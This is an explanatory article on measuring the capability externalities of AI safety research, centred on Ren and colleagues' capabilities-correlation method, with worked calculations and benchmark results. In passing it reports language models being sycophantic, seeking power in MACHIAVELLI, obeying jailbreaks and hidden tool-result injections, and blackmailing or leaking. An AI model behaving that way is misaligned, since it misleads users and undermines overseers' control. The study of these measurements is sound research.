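# Measuring the capability externalities of safety research results

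## What a capability externality is and why people want to measure it

A capability externality is a gain in an AI system's general abilities that comes about as a side effect of work on AI safety. Economists use the word "externality" for a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction, such as the factory smoke that neighbours have to breathe. In a typical case in AI research, a team trains a language model to give more truthful answers, and the training works but also makes the model better at mathematics or planning. A safety method can also make a model worse at ordinary tasks, a loss that researchers call a safety tax.

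The word "externality" suggests a harmful side effect, but most developers would welcome an unplanned improvement in a model's mathematics. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) introduced this sense of the term and explains why such a gain can be harmful. The paper is a guide for researchers who want to know whether their work lowers existential risk, the risk of something that permanently curtails humanity's potential.

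A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, which lets researchers compare models. GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, is a capability benchmark, and HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that a safe model should refuse, is a safety benchmark. General capabilities are what a model can do across ordinary tasks. Hendrycks and Mazeika list accuracy on typical tasks, decision-making over a sequence of steps in typical environments, and reasoning on typical problems. They restrict themselves to what is typical because of the no free lunch theorem, which shows that all learning methods do equally well when averaged over every problem that mathematics can define, so no method can be better at everything. "Typical" is still a loose word. In practice, a researcher treats scores on a few popular benchmarks as a sign of general ability, and a colleague who picks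 different benchmarks may get a different answer.

### Models A, B and C

Hendrycks and Mazeika make their case with a diagram that compares three models on a safety metric and on general capabilities. A researcher starts with model A and tries to raise its safety score. One method produces model B, which scores higher on safety and is exactly as capable as A. Another produces model C, which scores higher on safety and is also more capable. Only the step from A to C contains a capability externality. If B and C have the same safety score, a reader who sees only that score cannot tell which model is also more capable than A.

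The difference between B and C matters because, in Hendrycks and Mazeika's view, more intelligence can help safety or harm it. A more intelligent model avoids blunders more easily, but it can also do damage more easily or serve a malicious user better. They draw on the distinction between intellectual and moral virtues, under which an agent can be knowledgeable, quick-witted and rigorous without being honest or just. B is therefore an improvement on A, all else being equal, but whether C is one depends on whether its extra intelligence does more good than harm, which can't be determined from the safety metric. They add that capabilities are neither good nor bad in themselves and that humanity will eventually need them. Their argument only requires that the effect of capability on safety be uncertain. Someone who is sure that smarter models are safer will see nothing wrong with C, while someone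 who is sure of the opposite will count its extra ability as a loss. How much externalities matter is a separate dispute, which depends largely on what happens after a result is released.

Safety research and capabilities research can advance each other's goals, often unintentionally. Examples in *X-Risk Analysis* of capabilities work that helps safety include pretraining (training a model on a large general dataset before the specific task), which makes models more accurate and improves several measures of robustness, and better world models, which make an agent more competent and less likely to cause unforeseen consequences.

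Some goals that sound like pure safety can also raise general capability. One is making a model follow human preferences. When developers train language models on people's preferences about summaries, answers and computer code, the models become more capable in general, since people prefer smarter models. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest modelling timeless human values instead, such as friendship or knowledge. Another example is truthfulness, which they split into accuracy (being right), calibration (having confidence that matches how often one is right) and honesty (reporting what one believes). Work on accuracy plainly raises general capability, so they advise researchers who want a clear safety gain to work on calibration and honesty. The split is useful, but it only distinguishes the concepts. A training method that aims at honesty may still raise accuracy, so researchers have to check its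 effects.

### The safety-capabilities ratio and differential progress

Hendrycks and Mazeika want safety research to tip the balance towards safety, and say researchers should, "so to speak", raise a "safety-capabilities ratio". They give no formula for this ratio, and the obvious ones do not work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that model A scores 70 on capabilities and 50 on safety, B scores 70 and 60, and C scores 80 and 60. C is meant to keep the same balance as A, but dividing safety by capabilities gives 0.71 for A, 0.86 for B and 0.75 for C, so C comes out slightly ahead of A. Dividing the gains over A instead gives 10/10 = 1 for C and 10/0 for B, which is undefined. Rescaling either benchmark would also change both results.

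More precisely, Hendrycks and Mazeika write that safety research should improve safety more than it would have improved "by default". Testing this requires a comparison with a trend. Suppose that among existing models, ten extra points of capability usually come with ten extra points of safety. Model C is then only as safe as the trend predicts, so its gain beyond the default is zero, while model B has gained ten points of safety that the trend did not predict. A model D that scores 80 on capabilities and 75 on safety has gained 25 points of safety, 15 more than the trend predicts, but it has the same externality as C. D satisfies Hendrycks and Mazeika's basic request for a better balance. For researchers who want to be more cautious, they recommend avoiding externalities altogether, and only B meets that standard.

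The gain beyond the default is called differential safety progress, and the idea is older than the machine-learning literature on it. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, proposed "differential technological development". He argued that since people can rarely stop a lucrative technology, they should try to slow the dangerous ones and speed up those that reduce the dangers, so that, for instance, vaccines arrive before biological weapons spread. He considered a development neutral for security if it helps offence and defence equally, unless countries one regards as responsible carry it out.

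Bostrom compared technologies with one another. Hendrycks and Mazeika compare one property of a single model with its other properties, which are much harder to separate than, say, a vaccine and a weapon. Because of this, researchers can present a gain in general capability as a gain in safety, on purpose or not. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) named this abuse in *Safetywashing* and found that scores on many well-known safety benchmarks rise with general capability.

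### From the two-step advice to three things one might score

*X-Risk Analysis* recommends first measuring how much a method improves the safety goal, for example by the share of adversarial attacks a model withstands. It then recommends measuring the method's effect on results that correlate with general capabilities, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, or scores in Atari video games. With both measurements, a researcher can report whether the method changed the balance between safety and general capabilities and, if true, that it left general capabilities roughly unchanged.

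Their example is anomaly detection, a system's ability to notice inputs unlike anything it saw in training. They plot the ImageNet accuracy of a set of image classifiers against how well each one detects anomalies. Among ordinary models, more accurate classifiers detect anomalies better. A method that only raises accuracy moves a model along this trend, so the model is no safer than an ordinary one of the same accuracy. Other methods improve detection without a substantial gain in accuracy. This single plot of image classifiers shows that safety can improve without a substantial gain in capability, but it gives little evidence of how often that happens, especially in language models.

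The wording of the second step obscures the difference between two questions. Hendrycks and Mazeika want to know whether anyone could use the method to increase general capabilities, but they propose to find out by looking at how the method changes some benchmark scores. People easily confuse both questions with a third, about the benchmark itself. Each question concerns a different thing that can be scored.

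For a **benchmark**, the question is whether models that are more capable in general also do better on the safety test. Researchers can answer this by comparing the results of many existing models on the safety test and on capability tests, without applying a safety method. The result is a rank correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two orderings of the same items agree (1 if they are identical, −1 if they are reversed).

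To find out whether a method makes a model more capable, researchers apply it to a model and compare that model's scores on capability tests with the scores of the same model without the method. The difference in scores is specific to that method, that model, and the tests the researchers chose.

An experiment on one model doesn't show whether other people will use a finding or idea to build more capable systems, because that depends on what they do later, with other models and for other purposes. Any answer is a forecast, and so far mostly a matter of judgement.

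The three scores can disagree. In anomaly detection, for example, the first two differ because the benchmark correlates with accuracy, yet some methods raise the benchmark score with hardly any gain in accuracy. It would be a mistake to mark down those methods because their benchmark tracks capability. It is just as easy to make the reverse mistake of crediting a method because its benchmark is unrelated to general capability. A team might improve on such a benchmark by training the model on a great deal of extra text, which also makes the model much better at mathematics.

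A finding can advance capabilities without changing any model. For example, a study that explains how a language model stores facts leaves nothing to compare before and after, so its externality would naturally be recorded as zero. Another laboratory might still use the study to work out how to train models on half the data. Conversely, a method that visibly improves one small model may only repeat a trick that every developer already uses, in which case it adds nothing to what the field can do.

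### When AI systems do the research

One reason to measure capability externalities is that researchers' own judgment of them may be biased. *Project Proposal*, a forum post on trading off the capabilities and safety effects of AI research, suggests that prevailing attitudes to the trade-off could plausibly come from "motivated reasoning", because people want to carry on with their research, and from groupthink, because nobody around them seems worried. Its author knew of no thorough examination of the trade-off and proposed that one to four people study it, for up to two years if the question proved tractable, mainly to produce practical guidelines. Proponents of *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series of essays that lists minimal capabilities externalities among its three pillars, also hold that safety research which advances capabilities cannot safely scale to a broad research community. Small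 side effects that may not matter much from a few dozen people might matter from thousands.

The research community is now growing by adding AI agents as well as by hiring people. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten known faults of language models, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Five agents worked in parallel on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, wrote it up as a short paper, trained a small model for about half an hour on a single graphics processor, and sent the result to a separate evaluator for scoring. The best method for each fault came from roughly 150 that the evaluator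 scored. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while the team paid its human researchers $150 an hour. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents produce far more methods than a person could inspect by rerunning them, which is partly why the agents write the short papers.

The team tested for effects on general capability with GSM8K, MMLU (a broad multiple-choice exam of knowledge) and IFEval (which tests whether a model follows instructions). They disqualified a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of the three fell entirely below the original model's. This detects a safety tax, but a method that raised all three scores would pass just as one that left them unchanged would. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) likewise reports fixes for all ten faults "without degrading capabilities". Developers who want to use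 the fixes need to know that, but it leaves open whether some of the fixes also raised general capability, as in model C.

Other groups are building similar loops. *ReSI* (2026) describes a system that runs repeated rounds of automated experiments to develop safety training for a particular model, and accepts an update only if it passes a fixed "Pareto gate". A Pareto test, in the ordinary sense, accepts a change that makes something better and nothing worse, so an update that also raised general capability could pass.

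A setup that lets AI agents raise their scores on safety benchmarks would, as far as one can tell from its design, also let them raise their scores on mathematics or coding benchmarks if those were used instead. Owen Cotton-Barratt of the research organisation Forethought argues in *Three types of automated alignment work* (2026) that the abilities needed to automate experimental alignment research overlap very heavily with those needed to automate capabilities research, so he does not consider speeding up this kind of automation a priority. Anthropic's reason for pressing ahead is that safety research has to keep pace as AI begins to build itself. Both could be right, and how much to worry then depends partly on how much the automated safety work improves capabilities, which hardly anyone outside the laboratories can say. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Recursive Self-Improvement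 and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research institute RAND, that AI systems already automate significant parts of AI research, and that no systematic reporting exists on how much of the improvement in models comes from ideas that AI produced.

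## How the capabilities correlation of a safety benchmark is computed, and what it showed

Of the three kinds of score, the one for benchmarks has the most developed method. Ren and colleagues presented it at NeurIPS 2024, a large machine-learning conference, and applied it to several dozen safety benchmarks. They call each benchmark's score its capabilities correlation.

Their paper has two versions, one in the conference proceedings and one dated December 2024. The December version computes its correlations over a larger panel of models and reorganises the results. The figures below come from that version, except where the text mentions the conference version.

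### From a table of scores to a capabilities score

The method starts from a table B with one row for each model and one column for each capability benchmark, so B_ij is the score of model i on benchmark j. Ren and colleagues used twelve benchmarks. MMLU, MedQA and the ARC Challenge test knowledge, GSM8K and MATH test mathematics, and LogiQA tests logic. PIQA, HellaSwag, Winogrande and COPA test common sense, LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, and BBH is a mixture of hard reasoning tasks.

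The raw columns are hard to compare, because scores on one test may run from 5% to 60% across the panel and on another only from 80% to 90%. The team therefore standardises each column by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, the typical distance of a score from that average. Every column then has mean 0 and variance 1, so a test with a wide spread of scores doesn't dominate merely because of its scale.

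Principal component analysis then combines the columns. One can picture each model as a point whose position depends on its twelve standardised scores. If strength on one test went with no particular strength on the others, the points would form a round cloud. In practice the cloud is long and thin, since models that are strong on one test tend to be strong on nearly all of them. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is longest. Numerically it is a list of twelve weights, one per test, whose squares add up to 1. A model's capabilities score is its position along that direction, which is the weighted sum of its standardised scores:

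capabilities score of model i = w₁B_i1 + w₂B_i2 + … + w₁₂B_i12

A small invented case shows the arithmetic. Five models, P to T, have taken one test of mathematics and one of general knowledge.

| Model | Maths (%) | Knowledge (%) | Maths, standardised | Knowledge, standardised | Capabilities score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 20 | 50 | −1.32 | −1.41 | −1.93 |
| Q | 25 | 60 | −0.99 | 0.00 | −0.70 |
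| R | 45 | 55 | 0.33 | −0.71 | −0.27 |
| S | 50 | 65 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| T | 60 | 70 | 1.32 | 1.41 | 1.93 |

When two tests broadly agree, each always gets a weight of 0.71. S scores 0.71 × 0.66 + 0.71 × 0.71 = 0.97. Q beats R on knowledge, but R scores higher overall because its lead in mathematics is larger once both tests are on the same scale.

With more than two tests, a test gets a higher weight the more it agrees with the others. Ren and colleagues prefer this to a plain average. They derive the weights from the rank correlations between the tests, because a single outlying model could distort ordinary correlations.

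The analysis also gives the share of the variation between models that the first component accounts for. For two tests with rank correlation r, that share is (1 + r)/2. The two tests in the example rank the models in the same order except for Q and R, so r is 0.9 and the share is 95%. Two unrelated tests would give 50%, and twelve unrelated tests about 8%. For the twelve real benchmarks, the share was 70.8% among chat models and 78.3% among base models. One number per model therefore captures most of the variation on these tests, but misses more than a fifth of it in both groups.

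Each model's score is relative to the other models in the panel, so adding a model changes the averages and shifts every score. The team had to recompute the whole panel to add OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored well above the open models. Among the chat models, Mixtral 8x22B scored highest at 4.85 and the smallest Qwen 1.5 model lowest at −7.56. Llama-3 8B scored 1.10, close to the 1.21 of Llama-2 70B, an older model with almost nine times as many parameters.

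### From the capabilities score to a correlation

The next step brings in the safety benchmark. The same models take it, and the team turns the results so that a higher number always means a safer model. If a benchmark reports the share of attacks that succeed, for example, they use the share that fail. They then compute Spearman's rank correlation between the capabilities scores and the safety scores. When there are no ties, the formula is

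ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose the five models from the example take two safety tests, with rank 1 for the lowest score.

| Model | Capability rank | Rank on safety test 1 | d² | Rank on safety test 2 | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| Q | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| R | 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
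| S | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| T | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Sum | | | 2 | | 24 |

For safety test 1, ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. For safety test 2, ρ = 1 − 144/120 = −0.2. A developer who only trained a more capable model would expect a better result on test 1 but would have no particular expectation for test 2. Ren and colleagues write these correlations as percentages, so 0.9 becomes 90%.

A rank correlation ignores the size of the differences. If five models scored 90.1, 90.2, 90.3, 90.4 and 90.5 on a safety test, in the same order as their capabilities, the correlation would be 1, even though the differences would be too small to advertise. Ren and colleagues therefore also look at the slope, which is how steeply the safety score rises with the capabilities score. They consider a benchmark most open to safetywashing when both the correlation and the slope are high, but they apply this loosely, without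 a formula or a threshold for the slope.

### The compute correlation

The capabilities score depends on which tests go into it. As a check that does not, the team also correlates each safety benchmark with the amount of computation that went into training each model. They count this in FLOP, single steps of arithmetic. Where no public figure existed, they estimated it:

training compute ≈ 6 × training tokens × parameters

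A token is a word or a piece of a word. The factor 6 is usually explained as about two operations per parameter for each token the model reads (one multiplication and one addition), plus about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens would therefore have used about 6 × 2×10¹² × 7×10⁹ = 8.4×10²² operations. The team had figures for 21 of its 26 chat models.

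Among the base models in this panel, the capabilities score had a 96.5% rank correlation with training compute. Parameter count alone is a poorer guide to capability. In an extra experiment with Llama 3.1 models, Ren and colleagues found that larger models did not always do better, while training compute still correlated closely with capability.

The compute correlation tests something simpler than the capabilities correlation does: whether a developer could raise a safety score by spending more on training. It can't correct for a poorly chosen panel of models, because both correlations use the same panel.

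### The panel and the yardsticks

The panel had 27 base models, trained only to predict text, and 26 chat models, trained further to hold conversations and follow instructions. Ren and colleagues computed scores separately for the two groups and report the chat results by default. All were open models that anyone could download, from families such as Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Falcon, Yi, DeepSeek and Qwen. Eight of the chat models were different sizes of Qwen 1.5. The team left out closed models mainly because several tests need the probability a model assigns to each possible answer, which is hard to obtain for them.

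To check how much the scores depended on the choice of capability benchmarks, Ren and colleagues removed the benchmarks one at a time and recomputed the scores. Among base models, no removal had more than a small effect. Chat models were more sensitive. Removing BBH had a medium effect, and six other removals had small effects. Some individual models' scores changed by a large percentage, notably those of Falcon 40B and Gemma 7B. Both models are near the middle of the panel, where scores are close to zero, so even a modest shift is a large percentage change.

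Ren and colleagues give two reference points for judging how high a correlation is. The mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college-entrance exams designed to measure much the same thing, correlate at 81.5%. Among chat models, capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5% on average, with a standard deviation of 14.3 points. Ren and colleagues argue that a safety benchmark is hardly a separate measurement if it correlates with capability about as strongly as capability benchmarks do with each other. They treat anything below 40% as low.

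The 67.5% figure is nearly equivalent to the 70.8% of variance above. If every pair of the twelve tests correlated at exactly 67.5%, the first component would account for (1 + 11 × 0.675)/12, or 70%, of the variance. The figure is also a slightly lenient standard for a safety benchmark, which is compared with the combined score, because that score is less noisy than any single test. The fairest comparison is with the correlations between each of the twelve capability tests and that same score. Among chat models, these ranged from 61.5% for MATH to 89.7% for MedQA, and they are this high partly because each test contributes to the score.

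Later data also point to one dominant component. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, found a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories and 0.79 between benchmarks from the same category. Another Epoch AI analysis, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, also found one large component, plus a borderline second one that separated models good at agentic tasks (carrying out long jobs with tools) from models good at vision and mathematics.

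### Results by area

The table gives the main results. The first two columns of numbers are the capabilities and compute correlations for chat models, and the last is the capabilities correlation for base models. A dash means the team reports no comparable figure.

| Area | Benchmark | Capabilities, chat | Compute, chat | Capabilities, base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | MT-Bench | 78.7% | 79.8% | 64.2% |
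| | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% | 61.5% | – |
| Machine ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% | 81.6% | 70.3% |
| | MACHIAVELLI (utility) | −49.9% | −31.6% | −48.3% |
| | Sycophancy | −66.8% | −66.8% | −65.6% |
| Bias | BBQ, ambiguous | −37.3% | −17.5% | 30.8% |
| | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% | 2.8% | −31.6% |
| | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% | 34.2% | 14.1% |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | 81.2% | 83.1% | 69.7% |
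| Scalable oversight | GPQA | 77.7% | 77.2% | 80.4% |
| | QuALITY | 88.8% | 91.6% | 90.5% |
| Fixed adversarial tests | ANLI | 81.5% | 86.1% | 74.5% |
| | AdvGLUE | 65.5% | 69.2% | – |
| Jailbreaks | Human-written | −31.4% | −15.2% | −79.2% |
| | TAP | −42.8% | −22.5% | −78.7% |
| | GCG | −28.4% | −9.2% | −61.5% |
| Dangerous knowledge | WMDP, biology | −87.5% | −91.1% | −92.5% |
| | WMDP, chemistry | −81.1% | −83.0% | −90.8% |
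| | WMDP, cybersecurity | −86.0% | −85.7% | −88.4% |

By the team's own count, around half of the safety benchmarks they examined correlated highly with capability. These results are for 2024 models and are not fixed properties of the benchmarks. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), a later audit of safety tests for AI agents, a correlation of −0.45 on 21 models became −0.16 when newer models were added.

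Two tests of human preference, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, correlate with the capabilities score within the same range as capability tests do. In MT-Bench, a language model grades answers to 80 multi-turn questions, and in Chatbot Arena, visitors vote between two anonymous models. Ren and colleagues conclude that a developer could use such scores to present a larger model as better aligned. They also dismiss many of the distinctions people draw between alignment and capability as "distinctions without a difference". The data support their conclusion about these two tests, but many alignment researchers worry that a model might pursue goals its makers did not intend, which neither test is designed to detect. Ren and colleagues grant that if such cases persist as models improve, current alignment benchmarks fail to capture them.

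Scalable oversight, which aims to supervise AI systems on tasks that the supervisors can't fully judge, showed the same pattern. Researchers in this field often use GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages. A model does well on either by knowing and understanding more. Ren and colleagues count GPQA among the benchmarks that make up the capabilities score in the conference version of the paper, but treat it as a safety benchmark in the December version. This inconsistency is awkward for a method that starts by sorting tests into "capability" and "safety", although it fits their claim that GPQA is effectively a capability test.

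TruthfulQA consists of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions from models. Its multiple-choice form had an 81.2% correlation with capability. When chat models wrote their own answers, the correlation was 32.8% if the answers were scored for truth alone and 72.9% if they also had to be informative. Scoring for truth alone can reward evasion, since a model that replies "I have no comment" to every question says nothing false. For HaluEval, which tests whether models recognise made-up content, the correlation ranged from 18.4% on question answering to about 89% on dialogue. A team that reports a capabilities correlation therefore has to state which part of the benchmark and which scoring rule it used.

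Ren and colleagues found the most worrying trend in sycophancy. More capable chat models were more likely to repeat the answer a user seemed to want, giving a capabilities correlation of −66.8%, and base models behaved much the same. More capable models did better on ETHICS, which tests whether models recognise everyday moral judgements. The team suggests that scores on tests of moral knowledge rise with capability, while scores on tests of propensity, or how a model tends to behave, need not. They also warn against relying on this distinction without measuring the correlation, since scores on a new propensity test might rise with capability too.

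WMDP is a multiple-choice exam on knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Its score is inverted so that knowing less counts as safer. The strong negative correlations with capabilities are unsurprising, because WMDP is in effect another knowledge exam with the score reversed. Scaling up a model therefore can't be used for safetywashing on WMDP. However, a developer could still improve the score by making a model worse at everything, so a gain on WMDP should be checked for a safety tax.

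For jailbreaks, the capabilities correlation differs greatly between base and chat models. The team tested three kinds of attack on 410 harmful requests from HarmBench: 1,405 human-written prompts, attacks that another language model refined step by step (TAP), and strings of characters that an algorithm found using the model's gradients (GCG). Among base models, the more capable ones resisted much less, with correlations from −61.5% to −79.2%. The link was much weaker among chat models, probably in part because safety training had taught them to refuse. In the conference version, Ren and colleagues report a sharper difference on a test of whether models refuse to help with cyberattacks, where the correlation was −0.25 for base models and 0.55 for chat models. A benchmark's capabilities correlation therefore depends on how the models were trained.

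Bias tests mostly had low capabilities correlations, with the exception of one part of BBQ, a benchmark whose questions invite stereotypes. In BBQ's ambiguous part, the text doesn't contain the answer, and a model should say so. In its disambiguated part, the text does contain the answer, and the correlation for chat models was 76.8% because the task is then reading comprehension. BBQ includes the disambiguated part as a comparison, but Ren and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind reported it as a safety result for its Gemma models.

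#### Why the team distrusts arguments without measurements

For most areas, the December version lists arguments for and against treating the area as distinct from capability, and the team then shows that no one could have predicted the correlations from either set of arguments. Their best example is adversarial robustness, the ability to withstand deliberately misleading inputs. One argument is that robustness must be separate from capability, because people who tolerate poisons well are no more intelligent than others. The opposing argument is that scaling should solve the problem, because a truly intelligent system would not fall for crude tricks.

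Each argument fits some of the results. ANLI, a set of language puzzles that people wrote to fool the models of the time, had a capabilities correlation of 81.5%, while resistance to the GCG attack had one of −28.4%. Image classifiers showed a similar split. Accuracy on ImageNet correlated at 97.9% with accuracy on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that classifiers find hard, and at −41.8% with resistance to an attack that computes tiny changes to each image. Fixed sets of hard examples seem to become ordinary tests as models improve, whereas an attack that adapts to the model stays hard. AdvGLUE adds typos, paraphrases and other disturbances to an older language test called GLUE. Its capabilities correlation was 65.5%, compared with 61.7% for the same questions without the disturbances, so the disturbances did little to make it a separate measure.

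Tests of strict instruction following had mixed capabilities correlations. IFEval, which Chen and colleagues used as one of their three checks on general capability, had a correlation of 57.8% for chat models and only 16.6% for base models. The adversarial part of another test, RuLES, had a correlation of 16.1% for chat models. An unchanged IFEval score would thus have been weak evidence that a method didn't affect general capability, at least on the 2024 panel.

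#### The choice of capability and the direction of the score

The conference version also shows that a benchmark's correlation can depend on which capabilities are measured, which limits how far one should trust any single figure. Ren and colleagues split the capabilities score into mathematics, knowledge and common sense and recomputed the correlations for each. ETHICS correlated at 61.8% with mathematics, 83.1% with knowledge and 85.0% with common sense. For AdvGLUE, the figures were 37.0%, 70.8% and 59.9%. Since the team counts correlations below 40% as low, AdvGLUE would count as separate from capability when measured by mathematics but closely tied to it when measured by knowledge.

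The other concerns MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based adventure games that record how often a model seeks power or breaks ethical rules. In the conference version, the correlations for chat models range from 0.46 to 0.55, and the team reads them as showing that power-seeking declines as models become more capable. The December version has values of similar size but opposite sign, from −46.1% to −52.9%. According to its notes, the team negated the MACHIAVELLI score so that higher values mean safer. That negation is the most likely explanation for the difference, though the panels also differ. The December version adds that scores on this test changed little from model to model, so even a correlation with the correct sign would be a poor guide to how much power-seeking changes in stronger models. Anyone who computes a capabilities correlation should state next to the number whether a higher safety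 score means safer.

### Calibration: 95.5% or 20.1%

A well-calibrated model is correct on about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. Ren and colleagues compared two of the several measures of calibration on the same models, flipping both so that higher means better calibrated. Across chat models on MMLU, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while the root mean square (RMS) calibration error had a 20.1% correlation. Both figures are correlations with accuracy on MMLU, not with the capabilities score.

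The gap follows from the algebra. Let c be the confidence a model attaches to an answer, and a the share of its answers at that confidence that are right. The RMS calibration error only looks at the distance between the two:

RMS calibration error = √ E[(a − c)²]

where E means the average over all the model's answers. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and what happened, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The full version averages over all answer options, but the reasoning is easiest to follow for the chosen answer alone. At confidence c, a right answer contributes (1 − c)² and a wrong one contributes c². The average contribution is therefore

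a(1 − c)² + (1 − a)c² = a − 2ac + c² = (a − c)² + a(1 − a)

Averaged over all answers, this becomes

Brier score = E[(a − c)²] + E[a(1 − a)]

The first term is the square of the RMS calibration error. The second, which statisticians call the refinement term, depends only on how often the model is right, and it shrinks towards zero as accuracy approaches 100%.

Two hypothetical models show how this affects a comparison. Model X is always 60% confident and is right 60% of the time, while Model Y is always 100% confident and is right 90% of the time.

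| Model | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score (lower is better) | RMS calibration error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| Y | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

X is perfectly calibrated and Y is overconfident by ten points, yet Y has a much better Brier score because it is more accurate. Y's extra accuracy lowers the refinement term by 0.15, while its overconfidence adds only 0.01 to the score. Y would have to be overconfident by almost 39 points for the two effects to cancel. When the models in a panel differ widely in accuracy, differences in refinement outweigh differences in calibration, so ranking the models by Brier score comes close to ranking them by accuracy.

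The same pattern appeared in image classifiers, where the Brier score had a 98.5% correlation with accuracy and the RMS calibration error had a 15.2% correlation. For base language models, the figures were 98.6% and 2.5%. The 20.1% for chat models was lower than the RMS calibration error's correlation with accuracy on two other datasets, PIQA (47.9%) and MedQA (38.6%). Of the three, only the PIQA figure is above the team's 40% line. After temperature tuning, which rescales a model's confidence without changing its answers, all three fell to between −8.2% and 31.0%, while the Brier score's correlation with accuracy was above 95% on all three datasets.

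In the conference version, Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score got slightly worse as capability rose, which they took as a sign of overconfidence in stronger models. This is the opposite of the December finding, which fits the algebra better. The conference version compares Brier scores with the capabilities score, while the December version compares them with accuracy. That difference is unlikely to explain the reversal, because accuracy on MMLU correlates with the capabilities score at 83.2% among chat models.

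When a researcher compares two ways of adjusting one model's confidence without changing its answers, accuracy stays the same, so a better Brier score does reflect better calibration. The score is misleading when used to compare models of different accuracy. The RMS calibration error ignores how much a model knows. On a test with four options, a model that guesses at random and always reports 25% confidence has an error of zero. This is a limitation in general, but an advantage for separating a safety property from capability.

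### Recommendations, and why norms wear away

Ren and colleagues think that a rule to use metrics like the Brier score only while holding the model constant would weaken over time. The rule would keep a difference in capability between models from being mistaken for a difference in safety. But once a safety score becomes popular and also rises with capability, developers have a strong incentive to raise it by building a stronger model, even if the original paper sets a norm against doing so.

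One of the team's examples comes from image recognition. Early work on corruption robustness, meaning accuracy on blurred or noisy pictures, used metrics that controlled for a model's ordinary accuracy. Later papers drifted to metrics without that control, and robustness scores became more closely correlated with capability. Another example is the misuse of BBQ's disambiguated part, whose purpose its creators had made clear. As a counterexample, the team notes that researchers who work on detecting unfamiliar inputs still commonly hold the model constant. Two lapses and one success are thin evidence for a general law, but the incentive the team describes is real wherever companies compete on published scores. Holding the starting model constant also doesn't remove the problem, because two training methods can leave the same model with different capabilities, a gap the team doesn't discuss.

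Their preferred solution is to build the control into the metric, as the RMS calibration error does by leaving out the refinement term. Then nobody has to remember a rule. The December version recommends that

- creators of a new safety benchmark measure and publish its capabilities correlation,
- they look for safety properties that don't rise with capability and design benchmarks around those,
- developers claim better safety only when they have made differential progress, and check regularly whether older safety benchmarks have become entangled with capability as training methods change.

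In the conference version, Ren and colleagues also urge benchmark designers to aim for low capabilities correlations and method developers to aim for high ones. They argue that a low correlation marks a problem that larger models won't solve by themselves, so it deserves research effort. A good safety method then changes how models behave so that more capable models are also safer. They credit reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, with having done this for toxic language. Once the correlation is high, they argue, researchers can move on. They draw this argument from the "bitter lesson" that methods that exploit growing computing power tend to win.

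The team also cautions that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, because the test may be too small or too noisy to register progress. A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful, since people need to know how fast dangerous abilities grow.

Some benchmark creators, including those of RuLES, had published such figures before the paper, and others have done so since. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), for example, measures honesty under pressure to lie separately from accuracy. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty. Larger models thus tended to have more correct beliefs but were no more willing to state them under pressure.

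## When the correlation misleads

A benchmark's capabilities correlation depends partly on which models researchers include, how they score the answers and which tests they count as capability tests. Changing any one of these can move a benchmark across Ren and colleagues' 40% threshold.

Much of the evidence comes from *Safety, or Just Capability?*, the 2026 audit in which a correlation shrank once newer models were added to the panel. It is a preprint by five independent researchers, who call their analyses exploratory because they planned each stage after seeing the results of the previous one. They also ran each model only once on each test.

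### Too few models

The audit team ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from nine developers, all released in 2024 and 2025. R-Judge tests whether a model can recognise unsafe behaviour in records of what an agent did. InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the data its tools return, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful multi-step tasks. AgentDojo also uses hidden instructions, but only five models completed it. For capability, the team averaged each model's standardised scores on MMLU and GPQA.

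After seven models, the team thought it had found a trade-off. Models that were good at recognising harmless records in R-Judge (a score called specificity) tended to do badly on AgentHarm. With 18 models the trade-off was gone. Other correlations also moved as the panel grew:

| Correlation between | Smaller panel | Larger panel |
|---|---|---|
| R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety | −0.64 (7 models) | +0.02 (18 models) |
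| R-Judge specificity and MMLU | +0.85 (9 models) | +0.16 (20 models) |
| Capability and avoiding blackmail or leaks | −0.44 (21 models) | −0.16 (40 models) |
| Capability and resisting jailbreaks | +0.08 (21 models) | +0.34 (41 models) |

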